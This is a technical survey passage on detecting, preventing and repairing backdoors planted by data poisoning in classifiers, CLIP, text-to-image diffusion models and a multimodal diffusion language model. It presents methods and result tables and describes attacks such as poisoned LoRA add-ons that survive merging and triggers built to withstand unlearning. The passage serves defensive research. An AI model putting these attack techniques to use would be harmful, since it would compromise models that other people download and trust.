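*Anti-Backdoor Learning* exploits how quickly a model learns a trigger. The paper measured this by poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracking the loss on poisoned and clean images separately. The loss on poisoned images fell much faster for every attack, and for six of them it was almost zero after two epochs. A fixed patch that always has the same label is easier to learn than the many cues needed to recognise a dog.

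Discarding low-loss images early in training isn't enough, because some poisoned images still have a high loss and some attacks need only 50 or 100 images. After about 20 epochs, many clean images have a low loss too. The algorithm therefore widens the gap before ranking the images. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell\right], \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

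where $\ell$ is the loss on one image. Above 0.5 this is ordinary training. Below 0.5 the sign flips, and training pushes the loss back up, which is known as gradient ascent. Clean images hover around the threshold, while the loss on poisoned images falls too fast for the push to hold it there.

The algorithm then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. It trains on the full dataset for 60 more epochs to restore accuracy, and spends the last 20 epochs minimising

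$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{isolated}}[\ell]$$

The minus sign makes the classifier worse at giving the isolated images the attacker's label. These are the averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, five on a collection of traffic signs and four on a subset of ImageNet:

| Collection | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, defended |
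|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.73% | 7.69% | 83.55% | 84.76% |
| Traffic signs | 99.38% | 7.27% | 96.80% | 95.25% |
| ImageNet subset | 99.63% | 6.00% | 85.53% | 86.87% |

The threshold is essential for isolating poisoned images. Against a simple patch attack on CIFAR-10, it raised the share of isolated images that were poisoned from 26% to 100%.

Unlearning also needs only a small, pure sample of the poisoned data, whereas a filter has to find nearly every pair that contains a rare trigger. When 10% of the data is poisoned, isolating 1% of the data leaves nine tenths of the poison in place. When the developers discarded the isolated images and retrained from scratch on the rest, the patch attack still succeeded every time. Unlearning the same images cut its success rate to 3.04%. All the poisoned images share a trigger and a label, so training the classifier against 500 of them also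 breaks the association it learned from the other 4,500.

The defence is weaker against triggers that resemble natural image content. An attack that blends a pattern over the whole picture still succeeded 24.59% of the time on traffic signs, and one that combines ordinary objects succeeded 29.81% of the time on CIFAR-10. *BackdoorBench* (2024) also describes exceptions to *Anti-Backdoor Learning*'s central observation, in which images poisoned by patch attacks don't have a lower loss than clean ones. Later methods mostly refine the isolation step. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists one that divides the data adaptively, one that reduces false positives in stages and one that uses causal modelling to separate triggers from true classes.

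A text-to-image model has the shared trigger and target but lacks the class labels that the unlearning step depends on. A classifier trained away from one label has to move probability to the others, and the true class is a likely recipient. A denoising network, however, can increase its error by predicting almost anything, including static, so a version for text-to-image models would need to specify a better output, such as the clean starting model's prediction for the same caption.

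### Why one defence seeks low loss and another seeks high loss

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* flags low-loss examples as suspicious, whereas the loss filter that Nightshade's developers tested flags high-loss ones. Both can correctly flag the same image-caption pair because they compute its loss with different models. The filter uses a clean reference model, which has a high loss on mismatched pairs. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* uses the model that is being trained on the poisoned data. This model starts from random weights, so its loss is similar for every label at first, but it soon learns the trigger and its loss on the poisoned images falls.

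Fine-tuning a text-to-image model would combine the two situations. Suppose ordinary pairs have an average loss of 0.20 throughout. A mismatched poisoned pair might start at 0.30, because the model is still clean, and fall to 0.10 once the model has learned the trigger. A trainer who ranked the pairs by loss when the poisoned pair was passing 0.20 would not find it at either end of the ranking.

The loss on poisoned pairs may also never fall below that on ordinary pairs. A classifier's loss can approach zero on any image it has learned, but a denoising network can't predict noise that its inputs leave undetermined. If the target is always the same picture, the trigger determines nearly everything about the image, and the loss can become unusually low. But if the target is cats in hundreds of different poses, the trigger determines only that the image shows a cat, so the loss ends up near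 that of correctly captioned cats.

A better score might therefore be the improvement since the start of training. For each pair, the trainer would compute the loss in a frozen copy of the clean model and in the current model, and subtract:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\ell_{\text{clean}}(x,y;t_k,\epsilon_k) - \ell_{\theta}(x,y;t_k,\epsilon_k)\right]$$

Each of the $K$ draws uses the same timestep $t_k$ and noise $\epsilon_k$ in both models. The mismatched pair above would score 0.20 and an ordinary pair about zero. A correctly captioned picture of an unfamiliar painter's work would also score high, so the score would flag new subjects as well as poison. It also misses a clean-label poisoned pair that the starting model already predicts well.

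### How averaging makes the signal readable

Any score based on a single denoising loss depends more on the random timestep than on the picture. Suppose the losses for a pair are normally distributed across draws with a standard deviation of 0.3, and poisoned pairs average 0.03 less than clean ones. With one draw per pair, ranking by loss gives an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance. Averaging $K$ independent draws divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{K}$. With 400 draws, the standard deviation falls to 0.015, half the gap between poisoned and clean pairs, and the AUROC rises to 0.92.

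Using the same timesteps for every pair greatly reduces the number of draws needed. If the choice of timestep accounts for 90% of the variance, fixing it reduces the standard deviation to about 0.095, and 40 draws give the precision that previously took 400. A dataset of one million pairs still requires running the network 40 million times, though without computing gradients. Averaging also can't remove lasting differences between pictures, such as a detailed street scene being harder to predict than a clear sky, but subtracting the clean model's loss would remove most of them.

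The threshold $\gamma$ in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* would similarly need a separate value for each timestep. The denoising loss is always small at high timesteps, so nearly every pair there would fall below a fixed $\gamma$. Training would then increase the error on both clean and poisoned pairs and damage the model's ability to start an image.

### Sparse neighbourhoods in CLIP

CLIP, the pair of image and text encoders used in alignment filters, is trained on captioned web images, as text-to-image models are. Within each batch, training makes the vectors of matching images and captions more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. Several versions of Stable Diffusion also use a CLIP text encoder to encode prompts.

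Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, trained CLIP models on poisoned versions of CC3M and then used those models to find the poisoned samples. They could download only 2.3 million of the dataset's image-caption pairs. In the basic attack, the trigger is a small patch on an image and the target is "banana", so the poisoned model matches any picture with the patch to a caption about bananas. Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs, or about 230, was enough for the attack to succeed every time.

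Poisoned images lie far from the clean ones in the model's embedding space. Huang and colleagues compared each image with a random batch of 2,048 pairs and measured $d_k$, the distance to its $k$th nearest neighbour, with $k=16$. Their simplest local score divides this distance by the same distance for each neighbour $o$ and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

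A value well above 1 means that image $q$ sits in a sparser region than its neighbours do. A refined version, DAO, raises each ratio to a power that depends on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. To turn the score into a defence, they removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new CLIP model on the rest. These are results with a ResNet-50 image encoder, alongside those for the low-loss score from *Anti-Backdoor Learning*:

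| Trigger | Poisoning rate | AUROC, low loss | AUROC, DAO | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 0.279 | 0.999 | 100% | 0.0% |
| Patch, correct captions | 0.07% | 0.635 | 0.971 | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Colour filter | 0.1% | 0.617 | 0.996 | 78.7% | 9.6% |
| Faint cartoon overlay | 0.1% | 0.601 | 0.999 | 75.9% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 0.532 | 0.988 | 74.7% | 15.0% |

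The 10% cutoff is generous. Removing 1% was enough to stop the patch attack, and Huang and colleagues judged 5% sufficient for the other triggers. At 10%, at most one discarded pair in a thousand was poisoned in the patch attack. Losing the clean data did little harm, as ImageNet accuracy fell from 17.0% with the poisoned data to 16.2% after filtering. Much of what the detector removed was probably useless anyway, such as placeholders for pictures no longer available.

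They also compared filtering with two methods that change CLIP's training. One, SafeCLIP, separates the data into safe and risky parts and trains on them differently. It stopped the patch attack completely, but the colour filter attack still succeeded 54.5% of the time and the cartoon overlay attack 53.6%. Filtering and then adding a training objective that uses only images reduced every attack's success rate to 0.3% or less. For CLIP, at least, finding and removing poisoned data worked better than changing the training to resist it.

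The results depend on the encoder. With a vision transformer instead of ResNet-50, DAO's AUROC for the patch with correct captions dropped to 0.708, although that attack succeeded only 19% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest detecting poison with a ResNet-50, then training any model the developer prefers on the cleaned data. Detection took 15 minutes on four GPUs, not counting the roughly 100 GPU-hours needed to train each poisoned model.

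The low-loss score failed in all these tests. Huang and colleagues attribute this to noise, because CLIP's loss for a pair depends on the other pairs in the batch. This is the closest evidence for the similar problem that random timesteps would cause in a diffusion model. But noise alone would move the AUROC towards 0.5, and the patch attack's AUROC of 0.279 means that poisoned pairs usually had a higher loss than clean ones. The score averaged the loss over the first ten epochs, and for much of that time the model may not yet have learned the trigger from its 230 examples.

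The detector also found a backdoor that nobody had planted. The unmodified CC3M dataset contains 798 similar pictures with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger from one of these pictures, and adding it to other images produced the cake caption 92.38% of the time. Two attempts to make such a trigger for great white sharks reached only 45.37% and 13.09%. Text-to-image models trained on CC3M are exposed to the same repeated pictures, so searching for repetition could be useful even without an attacker.

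These experiments tested triggers in images, but a text-to-image backdoor needs one in the caption. The most direct benefit for text-to-image training is protecting the alignment filter from a backdoored CLIP model. If an attacker has taught CLIP to match every image with a certain patch to "banana", poisoned pairs with that patch and caption could pass the filter with high scores. A developer could also train a separate CLIP model on the suspect dataset and look for captions with sparse neighbourhoods. This would provide the paired embeddings the method requires, but an unusual caption about a rare bird might be as isolated as one with a trigger.

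### Dense clusters in encoders that learn from images alone

In *DIFT*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for the opposite pattern, embeddings that are unusually close together. They study contrastive learning without captions, in which an encoder learns to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture. Their defence begins during training.

After each epoch, DIFT finds the images with the smallest distance to their $k$th nearest neighbour. Some clean images also lie in dense regions, so the method compares each candidate with ten trusted images from every class. A clean picture of a dog should be close to the trusted dog images, while a poisoned image should be far from every class. A Gaussian mixture model, which fits two overlapping bell curves to these distances, separates the groups without a fixed threshold. DIFT labels only the images it flags repeatedly as poisoned,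 then extends that label to others with similar embeddings. It fine-tunes the encoder to push the flagged images apart, removes them and finishes training on the rest.

Zhu and colleagues poisoned 1% of each collection. The main attack hides its trigger in the frequencies of an image, and the ranges below cover three common training algorithms:

| Collection | Attack success, undefended | Filtering by clusters and retraining | DIFT | Accuracy lost with DIFT |
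|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.8–99.0% | 47.4–52.4% | 1.5–2.5% | 0.1–2.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.9–96.2% | 63.0–74.7% | 0.0–0.7% | 0.7–1.3 points |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.1–67.1% | 37.1–48.8% | 3.6–5.3% | 3.3–4.4 points |

The step that pushes embeddings apart is important, since without it the attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time in one CIFAR-10 test. As with *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, using the poisoned examples for unlearning is more useful than discarding them. The paper's proof that poisoned embeddings cluster is less convincing, because it assumes that adding the trigger already brings embeddings closer together.

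Poisoned images can look sparse in one test and dense in another, depending on how many other poisoned images are available as neighbours. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 usually contains no second poisoned image, so a poisoned image's 16 nearest neighbours are all clean and far away. At a rate of 1%, the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 include 500 poisoned ones, which can be each other's neighbours. Huang and colleagues saw part of this change in CLIP, where at a poisoning rate of 10% the AUROC of their sparsity score fell to 0.63 with 16 neighbours and returned to 0.9999 with 256.

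The same score still worked almost perfectly at 5%, when a batch held about 100 poisoned images, so the count isn't the whole explanation. The CLIP images must also have been less tightly packed than those in Zhu and colleagues' encoders. A trainer who doesn't know the poisoning rate should therefore look for both unusually sparse and unusually dense regions, using several values of $k$.

Text-to-image datasets have no fixed classes from which to choose ten trusted images. A trainer could collect trusted pictures of common subjects, but a legitimate picture of an uncommon subject would be far from all of them. Suitable embeddings are also harder to obtain. Contrastive training gives every image a vector that reflects what the encoder has learned, including the trigger, but a diffusion model's text encoder usually stays frozen during training, so its caption vectors can't change in response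 to the poison. The trainer would instead have to use activations inside the denoising network, which vary with the timestep and noise, or train a separate encoder.

### A language model that rewrites its poisoned training data

Wan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, defend models that receive a picture and a question and produce text. These models use diffusion, but the corruption is masking instead of Gaussian noise. At time $t$, each token of the answer stays unchanged with probability $\alpha_t$ and otherwise becomes a blank. The model learns to fill in the blanks by minimising

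$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid v,\,p,\,x_t)\right]$$

where $v$ is the picture, $p$ the question, $x_t$ the partly blanked answer and $x_0^i$ the correct token at position $i$. An image diffusion model corrupts every number in the latent code a little and predicts the noise as a continuous quantity. A masked model loses each token completely or not at all, and chooses the replacement from a fixed vocabulary.

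The direction is also reversed, with the trigger in the picture (by default a black square of 20 by 20 pixels) and the target in the text. Wan and colleagues trained the models to refuse to answer, insert a fixed phrase or describe a dog as a boat whenever the square appeared.

Their defence, DiSP, starts by training the model on the poisoned data, which gives it the backdoor. It then estimates how much each part of the picture influences the answer:

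$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta e_i^{\top} J_i^{\top} F J_i\, \Delta e_i$$

Here $\Delta e_i$ is the change from blanking visual token $i$, $J_i$ measures how the output scores respond, and $F$ converts that response into a change in the probabilities of the output words. A trigger that controls the answer should score very high. DiSP blanks the 30% or 50% of visual tokens with the highest scores, depending on the model, and generates a new answer with the model. This answer is usually normal because the trigger is hidden. DiSP repeats this for every training example, pairs the new answers with the original pictures, and fine-tunes the backdoored model on these pairs.

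The trainer needs full control over training and access to the whole dataset, but no clean examples and no knowledge of the trigger. The table compares attack success with an ideal filter that removes every poisoned example before the model trains again:

| Model | Target | Backdoored | Ideal filter | DiSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-V | Refusal | 98.5% | 95.0% | 1.0% |
| LLaDA-V | Inserted phrase | 92.5% | 74.5% | 0.5% |
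| LLaDA-V | Dog as boat | 94.5% | 78.5% | 0.5% |
| LaViDa | Refusal | 93.5% | 59.5% | 1.5% |
| LaViDa | Inserted phrase | 93.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LaViDa | Dog as boat | 90.0% | 26.0% | 1.0% |

A model trained only on clean data from clean weights had an attack success rate of zero, so the training on ideally filtered data, which gave poor results, must have continued from the backdoored weights. Those results therefore measure how well filtering repairs a backdoored model, and they don't show that perfect filtering fails to prevent a backdoor. A trainer with a perfect filter would discard the backdoored model and start again. DiSP's rewritten data could also be used to train from the clean starting weights, which would make DiSP a prevention method, but Wan and colleagues fine-tuned the compromised model.

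The choice of what to hide is crucial. With random masking or no masking, attack success stayed at 88% or higher. DiSP also worked against a patch of noise, four patches at once and a pattern blended over the whole picture. It kept attack success below 3% when the poisoning rate rose from 10% to 50%. Scores on a standard test of image understanding hardly changed.

The test conditions made the trigger's influence easier to detect. Most experiments used 1,000 examples with 20% poisoned, and one needed 40% to plant the backdoor. Wan and colleagues trained only the small component that passes image features to the language model. A model trained more fully on a few hundred poisoned pairs among millions might learn the trigger differently.

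Adapting DiSP to text-to-image models would mean hiding the most influential words of each caption, generating a new picture from the rest and pairing it with the full caption. If the trigger were among the hidden words, the new pair would teach the model to ignore it. Zhai and colleagues' experiment suggests this could work, since clean images captioned with the trigger quickly erased BadT2I's patch. But a picture gives a language model hundreds of visual tokens with overlapping information, and LLaDA-V kept about 90% of its test score with 45% of them hidden. A caption may have only ten words, and the most influential one is often the subject. Hiding "dog" along with the trigger would produce a picture of something else, which would add a new mismatch between caption and image to the dataset.

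## Who has the access to the training pipeline that prevention needs

DiSP works only for someone who holds the whole dataset and runs the training, and most people who use a text-to-image model do neither. Other preventive methods ask for less, but each still needs something beyond an ordinary training run:

| Method | Raw data to inspect or change | Clean reference model | Loss on each pair | Control of the loss or training code | Second training run |
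|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment filter | Yes | A clean CLIP | No | No | No |
| Recaptioning | Yes | A clean captioner | No | No | No |
| Loss filter | Yes | A clean text-to-image model | Yes | No | No |
| Robust loss | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noise in caption embeddings | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Penalty for drifting from the clean model | No | The clean starting model | No | Yes | No |
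| Isolating and unlearning suspicious pairs | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finding poison with a model trained on the suspect data | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Access to these things varies widely:

| Who | Raw data | Clean reference model | Loss on each pair | Control of the loss | Second training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer training from scratch | All of it | Only someone else's | Yes | Yes | Rarely affordable |
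| Company fine-tuning a public model | Its own data only | The public model, if it is clean | Yes | Yes | Usually affordable |
| User of a fine-tuning service | Own uploads only | Only if the base model is public | Rarely | Rarely | For another fee |
| Person downloading weights or an add-on | None | Rarely | No | No | No |

A company that fine-tunes a public model is best placed to keep poison in its own data from taking effect, but it has never seen the data used to train the base model. The user of a fine-tuning service can filter or recaption pictures before uploading them, but can't switch to a robust loss unless the provider offers one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) point out in *Mithridates* that such services usually expose a fixed set of operations, so an engineer can't inspect gradients or modify training.

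### Auditing a pipeline instead of rebuilding it

Even engineers with full access may not use it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov doubt that many engineers outside large companies would rebuild a working pipeline to stop an attack that may never come. They list what eight defences, mostly for classifiers, would add to a pipeline. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* adds three settings: the loss threshold, the share of images to isolate and the division of training into stages. Another defence splits training into unsupervised and semi-supervised stages and takes 3 to 12 times as long. A third requires an ensemble of 1,000 models. One of the eight needs an estimate of the poisoning rate, which the defender normally doesn't know.

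Their alternative measures how well the pipeline resists backdoors without changing it. The engineer plants a harmless backdoor in the training data at several poisoning rates, trains a model at each rate and records how often the trigger works. The resistance point is the rate at which the success curve stops steepening, or more simply the rate at which success is halfway between its lowest and highest values. The planted trigger is a patch covering 5% of the input, which a classifier learns very easily. Any realistic backdoor should need a higher poisoning rate, so the result serves as a lower bound.

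The engineer then searches for ordinary training settings $\lambda$, such as the learning rate and batch size, that maximise

$$\alpha\,A_{\text{main}}(\lambda) - (1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{trigger}}(\lambda), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\Delta_{\text{trigger}}}{\Delta_{\text{main}}+\Delta_{\text{trigger}}}$$

where $A_{\text{main}}$ is accuracy on the real task and $A_{\text{trigger}}$ is the success of the planted trigger. The two $\Delta$ values state the acceptable trade. An engineer who would give up 3 points of accuracy to cut the trigger's success by 100 points sets $\alpha$ to about 0.97.

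On CIFAR-10 the resistance point was 0.006%, or three images. Across several image and text tasks, the search raised it three- to fivefold with a small loss of accuracy. An increase of that size on CIFAR-10 would mean 9 to 15 images, which an attacker who can publish hundreds could easily supply. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest combining the method with quotas on how much data any one contributor can provide. They also warn that settings which stop a model from learning small groups of examples can hurt its accuracy on rare classes.

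The experiments used only classifiers, but the audit would suit text-to-image fine-tuning well. A trainer could pair a made-up word with pictures that have a coloured square in the corner, add 10, 30, 100 and 300 such pairs to separate copies of the dataset, and fine-tune a model on each copy. This would measure how many pairs a rare trigger needs in that pipeline. Repeating the runs with a robust loss or caption noise would show whether either defence raises that number.

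However, the lower bound is less certain for images. A model that already draws cats may need fewer pairs to learn to draw a cat in place of a dog than to learn to draw a new square, so the trainer would have to plant several kinds of backdoor. Each point on the curve also requires its own training run, which rules out the full audit for a model trained from scratch on billions of pairs.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assumed that training takes place in a trusted environment and excluded supply-chain attacks. Much of the recent work on text-to-image models assumes instead that someone else has already tampered with the weights. In *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the auditor is a government agency or a model platform that may not have access to the weights. The company under audit has unknowingly downloaded a backdoored model, fine-tuned it on private data and deployed it.

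### Add-ons that pass from user to user

The add-ons that people share most are LoRAs. Each one stores two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ for every layer it changes, and the user's software computes

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

where $W$ is the layer's original weight matrix and $\alpha$ is a strength that the user chooses, typically between 0 and 1. The files are often between 2 and 200 megabytes, so people easily download several and merge them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, cite a case study that puts the number of LoRAs trained on Civitai, a large sharing site, at 868,069 a month. The most popular ones have hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads.

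Users choose a LoRA by its preview pictures, description and ratings. The platforms check the pictures and text, and may look for copies of popular LoRAs, but they lack tools for finding malicious behaviour in the weights. Only the original maker has necessarily seen the training data.

Chen, Li and colleagues built an attack for this setting, PoisonLoRA. One version ties common words to propaganda or advertising, such as by putting a politician's face into heroic scenes. The other hides the ability to make harmful pictures behind a key that only the attacker knows. The attacker copies a popular paid LoRA and releases the poisoned copy for free, so that people have a reason to download it. The attack uses adversarial training against changes in the weights to survive merging. Defenders usually apply this technique to inputs.

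They report success rates of about 100% on Civitai and on Liblib, another sharing site, and neither platform detected the add-ons. The rate stayed near 100% when users applied the LoRA to a different base model or merged it with others more than five times. Someone who uploads such a merged model unknowingly passes on the backdoor. The researchers have reported the problem to the platforms.

Legitimate LoRAs make detection harder because many have trigger words, such as a made-up word that produces a particular character. A search for words with an unusually strong effect on the image would therefore flag legitimate ones too. An attacker's trigger word differs in that the LoRA's description doesn't mention it.

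### Why clean data doesn't clean a downloaded component

Fine-tuning a backdoored base model on clean image-caption pairs tends to leave the backdoor in place because none of the new captions contains the trigger. This happened with BadT2I's patch backdoor.

A backdoored text encoder is even harder to counter with clean data. Suppose the encoder gives a triggered prompt about a dog exactly the same embedding as the prompt "a cat". The denoising network then receives identical inputs for both prompts, so if it draws a cat for the ordinary prompt, it must also draw one for the triggered prompt. The company can't train the network to distinguish them, whatever data it uses, and the standard procedure doesn't update the encoder.

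With a poisoned LoRA, the arithmetic of merging protects the backdoor. If the user trains a second LoRA on clean pictures, the layer becomes

$$W' = W + \alpha_1 B_1A_1 + \alpha_2 B_2A_2$$

and training changes only $A_2$ and $B_2$. The poisoned product $B_1A_1$ is still there. The new term could cancel part of it, but clean captions without the trigger provide no signal to do so.

A compromised component also undermines defences that use it as a reference. A backdoored model gives a low loss to new poisoned pairs with the same trigger and target, so a loss filter based on that model lets them through. A penalty for drifting from a backdoored starting model keeps the new model close to it. Before using either method, a company should at least download each component from its original publisher and compare the file's checksum with the published one. A match shows that nobody altered the file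 after publication, but not that the publisher trained the component on clean data.

### Which defences the benchmarks cover

*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines nine attacks and four defences into a benchmark for diffusion models. None of the four defences acts during training. Textual Perturbation, by Chew and colleagues, edits the prompt. T2IShield looks for abnormal cross-attention, locates the trigger and edits it out of the model. Elijah and TERD were designed for triggers hidden in the starting noise, so they suit triggers in a prompt poorly.

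A trainer with trusted code still has to prevent data-only attacks. BiBadDiff, the attack in the benchmark that only poisons part of the dataset, had a success rate of 34.1%, but SilentBadDiffusion shows that more effective data-only attacks exist, so that score is not a good measure of the threat from data poisoning.

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* also starts from a finished model. The defender has full access to the weights and a limited set of harmless prompts, but knows nothing about the backdoor. At every generation step, the method summarizes the model's state in a short vector $r_t$ of measurements of the cross-attention, the latent code and the predicted noise, such as how concentrated the attention is and how much the latent changes between steps. A small network learns from harmless prompts to predict the next vector.

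The method averages a new prompt's prediction error over short windows of timesteps and takes the highest average as the anomaly score. It flags prompts whose score is too many standard deviations above the mean score of harmless prompts. It then looks for the trigger by replacing each word in turn with several words that carry little meaning and checking which replacement lowers the score most.

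The paper's theory gives a condition for this to work. Let $\eta$ be the largest prediction error on normal steps and $\delta$ the disturbance that the trigger adds to a step. A normal step has an error of at most $\eta$, and a disturbed step has one of at least $\lVert\delta\rVert-\eta$. The two ranges are certain not to overlap only if $\lVert\delta\rVert > 2\eta$. A backdoor that slightly changes the picture at every step could stay below that limit.

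The experiments used 1,000 harmless and 1,000 triggered prompts for each of five attacks, mainly on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL. The attacks included EvilEdit, Rickrolling, and MasqLoRA, which is distributed as an add-on. A data filter can't stop any of these three, so it makes sense for someone who downloads a finished model to test it.

*Backdoor Sentinel* requires less access. Its detector compares the noise predictions at neighbouring timesteps,

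$$\mathrm{TNC}_t = \mathrm{MSE}\bigl(\hat\epsilon_t,\ \hat\epsilon_{t-1}\bigr)$$

and looks for timesteps where this difference is much larger than in 500 clean samples. The auditor needs only a log of the predictions, which the model's operator can supply without revealing the weights. Wang, Gu and colleagues report that this raised average detection accuracy by 11% over earlier methods. It still depends on the operator's cooperation, and on someone submitting a prompt that contains the trigger.

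These tests don't measure how many poisoned pairs a model can train on before it learns a trigger, or whether a different loss raises that number. They also can't show which painters and dog breeds the model would fail to learn if the trainer used a prevention method.

### Repair with a known trigger

A team at the University of Southern California developed two repair methods and tested both on BadT2I backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.4. Both require the model's weights and the trigger, but not the training data or a clean model. They rely on the backdoored model still generating normal images when the trigger is absent.

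*Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates pictures with and without the trigger, then subtracts the average latent codes to find where the trigger acts. It replaces the affected regions with latent code from the clean prompt and smooths the edges. The steps described in the paper edit latents during generation and do not update the weights, so the model file would probably still contain the backdoor.

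Self-knowledge distillation with cross-attention guidance does change the weights. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, give the model a clean prompt and record its noise prediction and attention maps. They then train the same model to produce the same results when the prompt contains the trigger, by minimising

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{attn}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

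where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the squared difference between the noise predictions and $L_{\text{attn}}$ the squared difference between the attention maps. The clean prompt has no attention map for the trigger words, so the researchers tried three substitutes: random noise, a black image, and the map of a random word.

The table combines results from both papers. The removal rate is the share of triggered prompts that gave a clean picture. CLIP-IQA is an automatic score of image quality, where higher is better.

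| Method | Patch removed | Black-and-white style removed | CLIP-IQA, patch | CLIP-IQA, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.650 | 0.702 |
| Fine-tuning on original images with triggered captions | 97% | 81% | 0.674 | 0.637 |
| Concept erasure | 20% | 59% | 0.584 | 0.714 |
| Spatial attention unlearning | 100% | Partial, no figure | 0.702 | – |
| Distillation without attention maps | 97% | 90% | 0.693 | 0.705 |
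| Distillation, noise | 100% | 85% | 0.689 | 0.714 |
| Distillation, black image | 98% | 93% | 0.707 | 0.716 |
| Distillation, random word | 45% | 76% | 0.668 | 0.712 |

Distillation took 75 epochs, while fine-tuning took 200 and required the original images, which a defender usually doesn't have. Most of distillation's effect seems to come from matching the noise predictions. Adding the attention maps gained only three points on each backdoor, which could easily be chance with 100 test prompts. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues trained on the attention maps alone, they removed no backdoor in 50 prompts.

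The full trigger was "New Trigger". Knowing only "New" still gave a removal rate of 99%, and knowing only "Trigger" gave 95%. This is encouraging for defenders who know only part of a trigger, but training a model to ignore "new" could also affect an ordinary request for a new car, and that effect wouldn't show up in an image-quality score.

Neither method has reported results for object swaps. Wang, Gu and colleagues point out that if a backdoor turns "dog" into a zebra, unlearning the word also destroys the model's concept of a dog. Deleting the trigger from the prompt doesn't produce a useful clean prompt either, because it removes the subject too. Their repair method needs a triggered prompt caught by the detector, but not the exact trigger words. It generates variants of that prompt and fine-tunes the model only around the suspicious timesteps. Afterwards, an average of 98.5% of triggered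 samples no longer activated the backdoor, with a mild loss of image quality.

### Repair when the attacker expects it

*It is Hard to Unlearn Dogged Backdoor Samples in Diffusion Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper by Huang, Xiong and colleagues, tests an attacker who has prepared for the repair, unlike the attacker in those experiments. The victim fine-tunes Stable Diffusion v1.5 or SDXL on data that includes poisoned pictures of one concept, either Van Gogh's style or dogs, and later uses an unlearning method to erase that concept. The trigger is a 64-by-64-pixel patch in a picture that the user supplies with the prompt. The attacker optimises the patch on a substitute model, before and after unlearning, so that it brings the erased concept back.

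With 10% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the trigger restored Van Gogh's style in 72–91% of cases and dogs in 16–55%, depending on the model and on which of three unlearning methods the victim used. More unlearning reduced the success rate quickly at first, then slowly, and in some settings the rate stayed above 50%.

Incomplete erasure, rather than the poison, could explain much of the result. A rival attack that used adversarial prompts did almost as well, restoring Van Gogh's style in 72–91% of cases and dogs in 15–43%. The tests of different poisoning rates started at 2.5%, so they don't show how well the patch would work on an unpoisoned model.

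Huang, Xiong and colleagues also compared repair with prevention more directly. They gave triggered pictures to the poisoned model, the unlearned model and a model trained without the data that the victim wanted to forget, then compared the noise predictions. Cosine similarity to the poisoned model's predictions was 0.978 (an angle of about 12 degrees) for the unlearned model and 0.854 (about 31 degrees) for the model trained without the data. Unlearning therefore left the model much closer to its poisoned state than leaving out the data would have. But the model trained without the data was trained on none of the fine-tuning pictures of the concept, clean or poisoned, so the gap reflects more than the trigger's influence.

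In *Erased but Not Forgotten*, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in text-to-image models before applying six methods for erasing concepts. The triggers still produced the erased concepts, with success rates of up to 82% for celebrities and 94% for objects. The methods that explicitly search for other routes to the concept also failed.

These results favour prevention over repair when the trigger is unknown or the attacker has planned for repair. When the trigger is a known patch, repair works very well and takes far less compute than retraining. But no study here compares a preventive training method with later repair on the same poisoned text-to-image dataset, so the size of prevention's advantage is unknown.

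Once a screening tool or a user's complaint reveals the trigger, a trainer who has kept the dataset and a clean earlier checkpoint can search for every caption that contains it, delete those image-caption pairs, and fine-tune again from the checkpoint. A downloader doesn't have this option. Fine-tuning again takes little compute for a LoRA. A simple text search would miss a trigger made of synonyms or sentence structure. A model trained from scratch may have no clean checkpoint to return to, and Jha and colleagues consider full retraining impractical.
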